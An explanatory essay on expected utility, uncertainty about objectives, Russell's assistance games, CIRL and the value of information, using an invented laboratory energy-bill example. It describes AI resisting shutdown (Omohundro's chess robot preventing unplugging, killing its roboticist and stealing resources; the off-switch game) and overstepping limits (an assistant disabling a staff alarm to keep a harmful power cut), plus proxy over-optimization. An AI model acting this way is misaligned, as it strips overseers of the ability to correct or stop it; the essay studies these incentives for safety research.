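# Uncertainty about the objective as a form of expected utility maximization

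## Expected utility maximizers and five objections to them

Expected utility maximization is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent following it assigns each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and takes the option with the highest average. Economists, statisticians and control engineers use versions of this rule, and most of artificial intelligence (AI) is based on it. In nearly all of these uses, somebody writes down the numbers in advance and the machine takes them as given. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) thinks that fixing the numbers in advance is the mistake, and proposes machines that maximize human utility while remaining unsure what it is. Other researchers would rather weaken or restrain the maximizing. To compare these proposals, we need an exact statement of the rule and a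 clear list of the objections to it.

### The rule and its axioms

The idea took about three centuries to reach its modern shape. In Russell's short history, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximize the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with an internal quantity, which he called utility. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms. The definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, is

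$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here A is an option, o runs over its possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected utility maximizer takes the option with the largest EU.

The encyclopedia's example is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sun. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so carrying it is better. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it. The outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would now be better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. The decision thus depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, not just on the ranking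 of outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes a decision.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern imposed four axioms on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which yield prizes with known probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Its preference between two lotteries does not change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion (independence). If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

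Discussions of AI often draw conclusions from this theorem that it doesn't support. The theorem places no limit on what the utility function rewards, so an agent devoted to charity and an agent devoted to wasting electricity can both satisfy its conditions. It also doesn't establish that the agent contains a utility function or calculates with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a theorist can represent an agent as an expected utility maximizer, the theorist can also represent it as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and following a different rule of choice.

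Philosophers also dispute whether rational agents must satisfy the axioms. Completeness requires a person comparing the lives of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine to prefer one or be indifferent, but a sensible person might do neither. The encyclopedia takes a problem case for transitivity from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man earns $10,000 for each of a thousand imperceptible increases in an electric shock. He can reasonably prefer each setting to the one before it and still prefer the painless start to the agonizing end.

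### Fixed objectives

A fixed objective is a utility or reward function that the agent treats as fully known and does not revise. Russell calls building machines this way the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. For example, a route planner is given a cost function and a destination, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, is given a reward function. This works very well in chess and Go because the rules define what counts as winning.

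The formula above requires none of this. It needs some U, but it doesn't specify where U comes from or how sure the agent is of it. This matters because people who object to "utility maximizers" may be objecting to the fixed objective, to the maximizing, or to the idea of a single utility function, and answering one of these objections may not answer the others. A stated objective that only approximates what people want is usually called a proxy.

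### Five objections

1. The stated objective is wrong.
2. Hard optimization magnifies small errors in the objective.
3. A maximizer has reason to resist correction and to gather resources.
4. A maximizer damages whatever the objective omits.
5. A single utility function is a poor model of human values, or of real agents.

Hardly anyone disputes that stated objectives are usually wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. Russell sees very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly for systems used outside laboratories and games. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy. Its example is a self-driving car that should drive safely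 and comfortably. Imitating human drivers seems like a natural proxy, but a car can get better at imitation at the expense of safety and comfort. On its own, this objection is fairly mild, because schools and hospitals also rely on proxies, and a wrong objective does only as much harm as the choices it leads to.

The second objection is that strong optimization leads to exactly the bad choices. People often call this Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal well enough under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. In the best-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized against a learned model of human approval. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the proxy score kept rising while performance on the "ground truth" peaked and then fell. The ground truth was itself a fixed model standing in for human judges, so the experiment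 doesn't directly show that the same would happen with real human judgment.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat the question mathematically. One of their models starts with a probability for each state of the world and multiplies it by e^{kg}, where g is the value the agent gives that state and k measures the agent's optimizing power. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. The four possible settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to the humans, the last being a crash. The agent values the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, which is the result of chance alone, and 0.49 at k = 1. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to about 0.006 at k = 50, because the agent then crashes the trains almost every time.

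For finite worlds, they prove a general result: if humans consider no state perfect, a mistake about one state is enough to make a catastrophic proxy possible. For continuous worlds, they prove that such proxies exist however strict the test of agreement, because an agent whose values have a thin spike at the worst state can still pass it. The theorems don't show how likely these proxies are. Cross and colleagues admit that the spiked function is unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

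Less contrived errors can also do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to the real goal, and the best policy under the proxy is to stay there. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that if exceptionally good outcomes are more common than exceptionally large errors in the proxy, a very high score is still a good sign and optimization remains useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that not all proxies become harmful and that stronger optimization does not always hurt. The objection therefore holds only under some conditions, and it is strongest where nobody has checked the top-ranked options.

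The argument about resisting correction comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the clearest illustration, a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so anything that prevents the unplugging raises its expected utility. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist raises expected utility further, since the utility function doesn't penalize murder. The robot also has reason to prevent anyone from adding checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess. Money and computing power help it win, so it has reason to acquire both, by theft if necessary.

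Some critics replied that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation. The chess robot's utility function depends only on chess, but the robot would still resist shutdown because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a small formal game. It finds that an agent that treats its reward function as given has an incentive to disable its off switch, except when the human at the switch is perfectly rational. A later theorem on power-seeking formalizes the part of the argument about resources.

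Omohundro's argument does need an agent that foresees its own shutdown and has some means of preventing it. He also allows exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals. An agent's drive to resist such changes would do no harm if its objective were exactly right. The drive is dangerous because the objective may contain mistakes, and an agent that resists changes to it hinders the people who might fix them.

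A machine damages what its objective omits because doing so frees resources it can use to raise its score. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an included attribute, and raise its score. Every omitted attribute therefore ends at its minimum.

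A second theorem gives the condition under which this becomes a disaster. Suppose that, for any level of human utility, the states above that level form a bounded set, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

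Including every attribute in the agent's objective doesn't quite solve the problem. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners' does, but weights them differently. Depending on which combinations are feasible, the agent may sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They report that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the earlier model insightful but too narrow in the proxies it considers, since a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true objective.

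The last objection would apply even if the designer were perfectly careful. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that utility functions describe people badly, because people depart from maximization in systematic ways, build their preferences out of reasons and values, and may hold values that have no common measure. They also deny that a rational agent, human or artificial, has to maximize expected utility.

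Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, supports this objection with results from population ethics. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is that, for any very happy population, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Eckersley says that learning the ranking from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use a strict objective function, and suggests alternatives such as preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

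A defender can correctly answer that a machine that has to act will trade these goods off in each choice, whether or not anyone specified the rate. But it doesn't follow that one stable function underlies all its choices. The field has mostly kept using utility maximization despite this problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 87% used utility maximization, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined values. They built the sample outward from four much-cited papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, a method that has utility maximization built in. The 87% figure is therefore less surprising than it looks, as they acknowledge.

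### The laboratory's energy bill

An invented example makes it easier to see which proposal answers which objection. A laboratory asks an AI assistant to cut its energy bill. The building also contains freezers full of samples, which nobody thought to mention. The assistant has four options:

| Option | Utility if only the bill matters (the proxy) | Utility if the freezer samples also matter |
|---|---|---|
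| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the thermostat | 4 | 4 |
| Schedule heating and lights | 6 | 5 |
| Cut all power at night | 20 | −30 |

Each option has a known result, so its expected utility is its entry in the column. An assistant that maximizes the proxy compares 0, 4, 6 and 20 and cuts the power, which scores highest. If the samples matter, the laboratory gets −30 when scheduling would have given it 5, even though the assistant maximized the proxy correctly.

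Testing might easily have missed the problem, because over the first three options the two columns agree to within one point and have a correlation of 0.99. Cutting the power has both the highest score and the only large error, because it saves so much by switching off the freezers too.

Now suppose the night staff would stop a power cut if an alarm told them about it, and the assistant could disable the alarm but would lose some points on the proxy's scale by doing so. Scheduling is worth 6 and an uninterrupted power cut 20, so disabling the alarm gives a higher score than scheduling if it loses fewer than 14 points. The second column has a different weakness, which is that it sets an exchange rate between ruined samples and money, and a biologist with irreplaceable samples might refuse to name one.

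A designer who wants to prevent the power cut can change what the assistant maximizes, how hard it maximizes, or what it subtracts from the score. To change what it maximizes, the designer can replace the first column with the second or, when nobody is sure which column is right, give each some weight, as Russell's proposal does. Satisficing (accepting any option that is good enough) and quantilization (picking at random among the better options of a trusted distribution) can keep the bill as the objective without requiring the top score. An impact penalty keeps both the bill and the maximizing but subtracts points from each option according to how much it changes the world. Scheduling then beats the power cut once the power cut's penalty is more than 14 points higher than scheduling's.

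## How a prior over utility functions enters the calculation

Russell's proposal in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* rests on three principles. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is initially unsure what those preferences are. Whatever it learns about them ultimately comes from human behavior, which Russell takes broadly to include commands, requests, permissions, the things people build, and even their failure to act.

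These principles leave most of the expected utility formula alone. Let θ stand for one hypothesis about what people want, U_θ for the utility function that goes with it, and P(θ) for its prior, the probability the agent gives it before seeing any evidence. The agent takes the option A with the largest

$$EU(A)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U_\theta(o)$$

The inner sum is ordinary expected utility, calculated as if θ were true, and the outer sum averages the results over the hypotheses. The agent still assigns probabilities, takes an expectation and picks the action with the highest value. But the objective is now a fact about people that the agent doesn't know, rather than part of its design as in the standard model.

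*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot one unchanging objective, which is to maximize reward for the human. The robot gets better at this as it learns what the human's reward function is. If it watches somebody make coffee every morning, it should conclude that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

Daniel Dewey had described a similar design, the "value learner", in 2011. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learning agent aims to maximize its reward, and that this goal will often conflict with people's goals. A value learner instead starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. Its designers have to supply both the pool and the rule, and Russell's design requires the equivalent.

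### When the agent can learn nothing

Suppose that the agent will never get any evidence about θ. We can then swap the order of the two sums:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\Big[\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,U_\theta(o)\Big]=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,\bar U(o)$$

The bracket gives one number for each outcome, so Ū is an ordinary utility function. An agent that is unsure among the candidates therefore ranks every option exactly as an agent certain of Ū would. The same holds for long plans if every observation the agent might make along the way is equally likely under all the hypotheses, because the agent's probabilities then stay at P(θ) and it uses the same average for every later choice.

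In the laboratory example, suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that only the bill matters and 0.2 to the hypothesis that the samples matter too.

| Option | Only the bill matters (0.8) | Samples also matter (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the thermostat | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Schedule heating and lights | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Cut all power at night | 20 | −30 | 10 |

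The assistant still cuts the power, even though it thinks there is a one in five chance that doing so will be a disaster. It would prefer scheduling only if it put the probability that the samples matter above 2/7, or about 0.29. The prior has only narrowed the power cut's lead over scheduling from 14 points to 4.2. The assistant could also still have a reason to disable the alarm. If the night staff would stop any power cut, whether or not the samples matter, their stopping it is no evidence about the samples, and disabling the alarm is worthwhile as long as doing so loses fewer than 4.2 points.

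The averaging result shows that uncertainty about the objective doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, though people often assume it does. An agent can be very unsure what people want and still do something drastic, provided that action has the highest average utility and the agent would learn nothing useful by waiting.

### What evidence changes

Russell accepts the averaging result when nothing can resolve the uncertainty. But he calls it "invalid" to reduce the possible objectives to a single average when the machine can get more evidence about the true one. On his account, the main difference between the old model and the new one is that in the new one, the machine gets information about preferences from people while it is running.

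Adding an observation to the example shows why the step fails. Suppose a technician sometimes checks the freezer temperatures before going home, and the assistant sees whether this happened before it decides. The technician checks with probability 0.9 if the samples matter, and with probability 0.1, out of habit, if they don't. After seeing a check, the assistant raises its probability that the samples matter from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The power cut now has an expected utility of −14.6 and scheduling 5.3, so the assistant schedules. If it sees no check, the probability falls to about 0.03, the power cut has an expected utility of 18.6, and the assistant cuts the power. No single column of four numbers can produce both choices, because scheduling would have to score higher than the power cut in one case and lower in the other.

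The general formula has to include what the agent sees. Let h be a complete history of observations, actions and results, and let π be the agent's policy, its rule for acting on what it has seen so far. The value of the policy is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid h)\,U_\theta(h)$$

Dewey's value learner maximizes an expression of this form. The weight on each candidate is now P(θ | h), its probability given the evidence in h, so the weights differ from one history to another. When histories carry no evidence about θ, P(θ | h) equals P(θ) and the formula reduces to the averaged one.

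Russell's word "invalid" needs some care. The inner sum in the last formula is a single number for each h, so a designer could in principle write a table with an entry for every possible history, including everything people might do in it. A machine that took this table as its fixed objective would behave exactly like the uncertain one. An uncertain agent is therefore still an expected utility maximizer with a definite utility function, but that function covers whole histories, including human behavior, and not just results such as the size of the bill. In practice nobody could write the table, but the prior provides a way to generate its entries from a list of hypotheses and a model of how people behave under each of them.

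Russell describes the standard model as "an extreme special case" of the new one. He thinks it is suitable only where people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. In the formula, this means one candidate utility function has a prior of 1. The averaging result shows that an agent with a spread-out prior also acts on a fixed objective if it has no prospect of evidence. A designer who wants the benefits of uncertainty therefore has to provide continuing evidence as well as a reasonable prior.

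### A common scale for the candidates

An agent that averages utility functions needs to put them on a common scale. The unit is arbitrary when there is only one function, but when an agent averages two, multiplying one of them by ten has the same effect on its choices as making that hypothesis ten times as probable relative to the other. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* raises this problem for a single agent that is unsure of its own utility function. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates it with two moral theories, where the second gets far too much weight because its values are expressed in "micro-utils" and the first's are in "utils".

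The laboratory's decision is quite sensitive to this. If we multiply the samples column by 1.6, the power cut and scheduling both average 6.4, and with any larger multiplier the assistant schedules. Yet as a description of what the laboratory wants if the samples matter, the multiplied column is no different from the original. (Adding a constant to a column is harmless, since it raises every option's average by the same amount.)

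The table avoids the problem by stipulating that doing nothing is worth 0 in both columns and lowering the thermostat is worth 4 in both. Two outcomes that each keep the same value under every hypothesis are enough to fix the zero and the unit. A designer could do the same with money, by assuming that a dollar saved is worth the same whatever else people care about. But that assumption is substantive, and it might well be false for a laboratory whose samples are worth more than its building.

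Another approach is to rescale each candidate by a rule. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes several, including "max-min", which gives each candidate's best option a 1 and its worst a 0, and "max-mean", which gives the best option a 1 and the mean a 0. Applied to the four options, both rules still lead to a power cut when the probability that the samples matter is 0.2. However, the assistant stops cutting the power above about 0.41 under max-min and above about 0.25 under max-mean. At a probability of 0.3, it would therefore cut the power under max-min but not under max-mean, and neither rule is obviously the right one. Both rules also depend on which options are on the list, so adding a fifth option that nobody would choose could change the decision among the other four.

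The convention used to scale candidate utility functions can change how much each one influences an average. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's preferences as a list of weights on different features of an outcome. It fixes the size of the weights, either by making them sum to 1 or by making the list, treated as a vector, have length 1. These conventions are interchangeable for describing one person, but the choice would matter if a machine averaged several candidates. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both sum to 1. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves the first unchanged but multiplies the second by 1.41, which gives the evenly balanced candidate more influence.

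Some candidate utility functions may have no correct common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests that utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, may be fundamentally incomparable. It proposes averaging only the theories that share a scale and using another method for the rest. Russell's formula doesn't allow this, because it needs every U_θ in the same units.

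### Assistance games

An assistance game turns the proposal into a formal model in which evidence comes from a person who is also acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method in the name, infers a reward function from someone's behavior, on the assumption that the person is acting well and taking no account of the observer. A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these ingredients:

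| Symbol | Meaning | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Which equipment is running, and the condition of the samples |
| A^H, A^R | Actions available to the human and the robot | What the staff do; the assistant's four options |
| T(s′ \| s, a^H, a^R) | Probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions | Whether the freezers warm up |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters | "Only the bill matters" and "the samples matter too" |
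| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players share | The entries in the two columns |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | Prior over the starting state and the parameter | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much later rewards count |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, take an action, and see the other's action. Both aim to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards under the true θ. The designer sets the scale of rewards across different values of θ by writing a single function R that takes θ as an input.

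Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though the objective includes neither. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that CIRL is meant to be the simplest base case of an assistance game. The off-switch game is another assistance game.

Games in which two cooperating players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single imagined coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "check the freezers if the samples matter, and otherwise go home". The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard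 model of planning in which part of the state is hidden. Here the state is the pair (s, θ), with θ hidden, so there are |S| × |Θ| possible states.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief b, its present probabilities for the θs. When the human takes action a^H, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

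Here π_H is the probability that a human with preferences θ would act this way in state s. In the laboratory example, b is a single number, the probability that the samples matter, and the technician's visit raised it from 0.2 to 0.69. Planning over beliefs means valuing an action for its immediate reward and for the beliefs and states it may lead to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example that involves both learning and averaging. A human makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. On seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The human won't act again, so the robot has nothing more to learn.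 The averaging result now applies, and the paper proves that the robot's best policy at this stage is to act as if θ were exactly 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

The robot's presence also changes the human's best move. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them for a reward of 1.02, rather than one of each for 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would go on to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, whereas a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 at first therefore gains 4.1 later. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a person ignoring the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed the human was ignoring it would therefore see one of each and conclude that θ is 0.5, when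 it could be anywhere in that range.

The reduction to a POMDP assumes that the human and the robot agree on a joint plan in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is clearly infeasible in reality, since nobody can program the human. The reduction still gives an upper limit on what the pair could achieve and shows a designer what the robot needs to keep track of. It does not address how the two would come to understand each other.

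### Computing what the agent should do

The coordinator's problem is still large. If the human has |A^H| actions and there are |Θ| hypotheses, the coordinator must choose at each step from |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules for the human, and must also choose the robot's action. If the human and the robot have four actions each and there are ten hypotheses, that makes about four million combinations.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed most of this computation. A Bellman update works backward from the end of a plan, computing the value of acting now from the value of what comes later. Since the human knows θ, the planner can compute how the human would respond to any robot plan. It can then discard every other rule for the human's behavior and search only over the robot's actions. The paper tested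 this on a cooking game in which the robot has to work out which recipe the human wants. With three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the standard one took 395. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in about 0.3 seconds. The update also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to choose better actions and the planner knows how those probabilities depend on the actions' values.

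Six recipes cover only a tiny part of the space of human preferences. In the same 2021 interview, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He didn't expect that building current systems as solutions to these games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the inference methods of the time couldn't track the right kinds of uncertainty about objectives.

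*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game set in a version of Minecraft, where a human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and the assistant doesn't know which house. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Whatever the goal, each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, so all the candidate utility functions share a scale.

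Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to reward. The assistant trained with it built essentially none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7%. With these rewards, acting on a block increases expected reward only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that the action is right. Early in training it is nearly always wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which reduces the noise. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from acting and acting instead.

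AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The search requires the reward and the next state, which in this game depend on the hidden goal and on the human. The network therefore has four outputs: a suggested action, an estimate of the situation's value, a prediction of the goal and a prediction of the human's next action. The goal prediction gives probabilities for the type of block at each location, which makes a belief over 10^400 houses manageable. Because the reward is a sum over blocks, these probabilities are enough to calculate the expected immediate reward of any placement.

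The assistant built 27% of the structure when working with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Removing the search after training did not change the results, so the network had learned to act well without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate an expert assistant. With a more realistic simulated human, the fine-tuned assistant built about 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero, which was trained on the assistance game, built 26%. Real participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero would often remove the remaining wrong blocks itself after they had removed one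 or two.

This is good evidence that objective uncertainty can work with a huge space of goals, but weaker evidence about open-ended human preferences. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior was about as good as a prior can be, and a house plan specifies exactly where each block belongs. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the method directly with training on human ratings, which they judged hard to apply to this game.

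For language models, they suggest treating chat messages as actions and written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but its reward would be the judge's verdict, which is a proxy for what a user wants.

Two papers from July 2026 address whether any method comes with a guarantee, a question AssistanceZero leaves open. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts on it. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 joint policies. The paper's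 algorithms still run in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game. The human's algorithm changes its policy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt to each change.

Over time, the pair is guaranteed to earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this level grows roughly as T^{3/4}, or as T^{1/2} if the two players start with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. There is also a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 63% in every game unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, though particular games may be much easier.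 The assistant has more to learn from in this model than in CIRL, because it sees its reward after every round as well as the human's behavior.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that is easy to solve exactly. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a square, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. A human who ignores the robot will place a block at the side if they want the square, and will choose either position with equal probability if they want the L. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the square, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability only to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top. A human who wants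 the square then can't get it even by placing the first block on top, because the robot would complete the L by adding one at the side.

In their solution, the robot assumes the human has anticipated this. A human who wants the L does better by starting on top, because the robot reliably responds correctly to that. A block at the side therefore comes to mean the square. The robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever its prior was. This works exactly when every goal has at least one signaling action of its own and signaling doesn't make the human worse off. Finding the solution takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of human actions, and the number of robot actions. If an action is the best signal for two goals, the robot learns only part of what it needs, and the method doesn't yet cover that case.

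The method also assumes that the human actually signals. Suppose the robot starts with an accurate probability of 0.2 for the square. If people signal, the new robot always builds the right shape, while the literal-minded one fails whenever they want the square, which is 20% of the time. If people ignore the robot, the literal-minded one still fails 20% of the time, but the new robot fails 40% of the time, because half of those who want the L will place a block at the side without intending it as a signal.

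Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, so people have more control over the result even if its model of them is wrong. This is true for someone who knows the code or can learn it. Malik and colleagues had found a similar dependence in the cooking game. The pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, about 70% when a rational human acted as if alone, and about 40% when that human also made mistakes. In a small pilot study, they found some encouraging signs that real people do teach, though they describe it as very preliminary.

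## Why an uncertain maximizer asks and accepts being switched off

If the laboratory's assistant has to decide at once, it cuts the power, because that has an expected utility of 10 when the probability that the samples matter is 0.2. Suppose that it can first ask a manager, who knows whether the samples matter and will answer honestly. If only the bill matters, the assistant will then cut the power and get 20. If the samples matter too, it will schedule the heating and lights and get 5. Asking first therefore has an expected utility of

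$$0.8\times 20+0.2\times 5=17$$

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. Here it is 17 − 10 = 7 points. If the manager's time is worth 1 point, the assistant still asks, since 17 − 1 = 16 is more than 10.

The assistant asks because one of the two answers would change its decision and save 35 points, so the designer didn't need to add a rule about asking. Let p be the probability that the samples matter. When p is below 2/7, the assistant would otherwise cut the power, and asking gains 35p. When p is above 2/7, it would otherwise schedule, and asking gains 14(1 − p). The gain is greatest, at 10 points, when p is 2/7 and the power cut and scheduling are equally good. It falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If asking loses 1 point, the assistant asks only if p is between about 0.03 and 0.93.

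Weaker evidence also helps. If the assistant waits to see whether the technician checks the freezers, its expected utility is 15.2, so the observation is worth 5.2 points. The check can mislead the assistant. With probability 0.08, only the bill matters but the technician checks out of habit, and the assistant schedules for 6 points when it could have had 20. But with probability 0.18, the samples matter and the technician checks, which turns a loss of 30 into a gain of 5. Weighted by probability, the useful checks add 6.3 points to expected utility and the misleading ones subtract 1.1.

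### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was not quite the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Let E range over the things an agent might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of option A after the agent has learned E. Then

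$$\sum_{E}P(E)\,\max_{A}EU(A\mid E)\;\ge\;\max_{A}EU(A)$$

The left side is the value of learning E before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The present expected utility of the option that looks best now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible E. After learning E, the agent can still take that option, and it will switch only to one that looks better. The left side is therefore at least as high as the right, and strictly higher unless some single option would be best whatever the agent learned.

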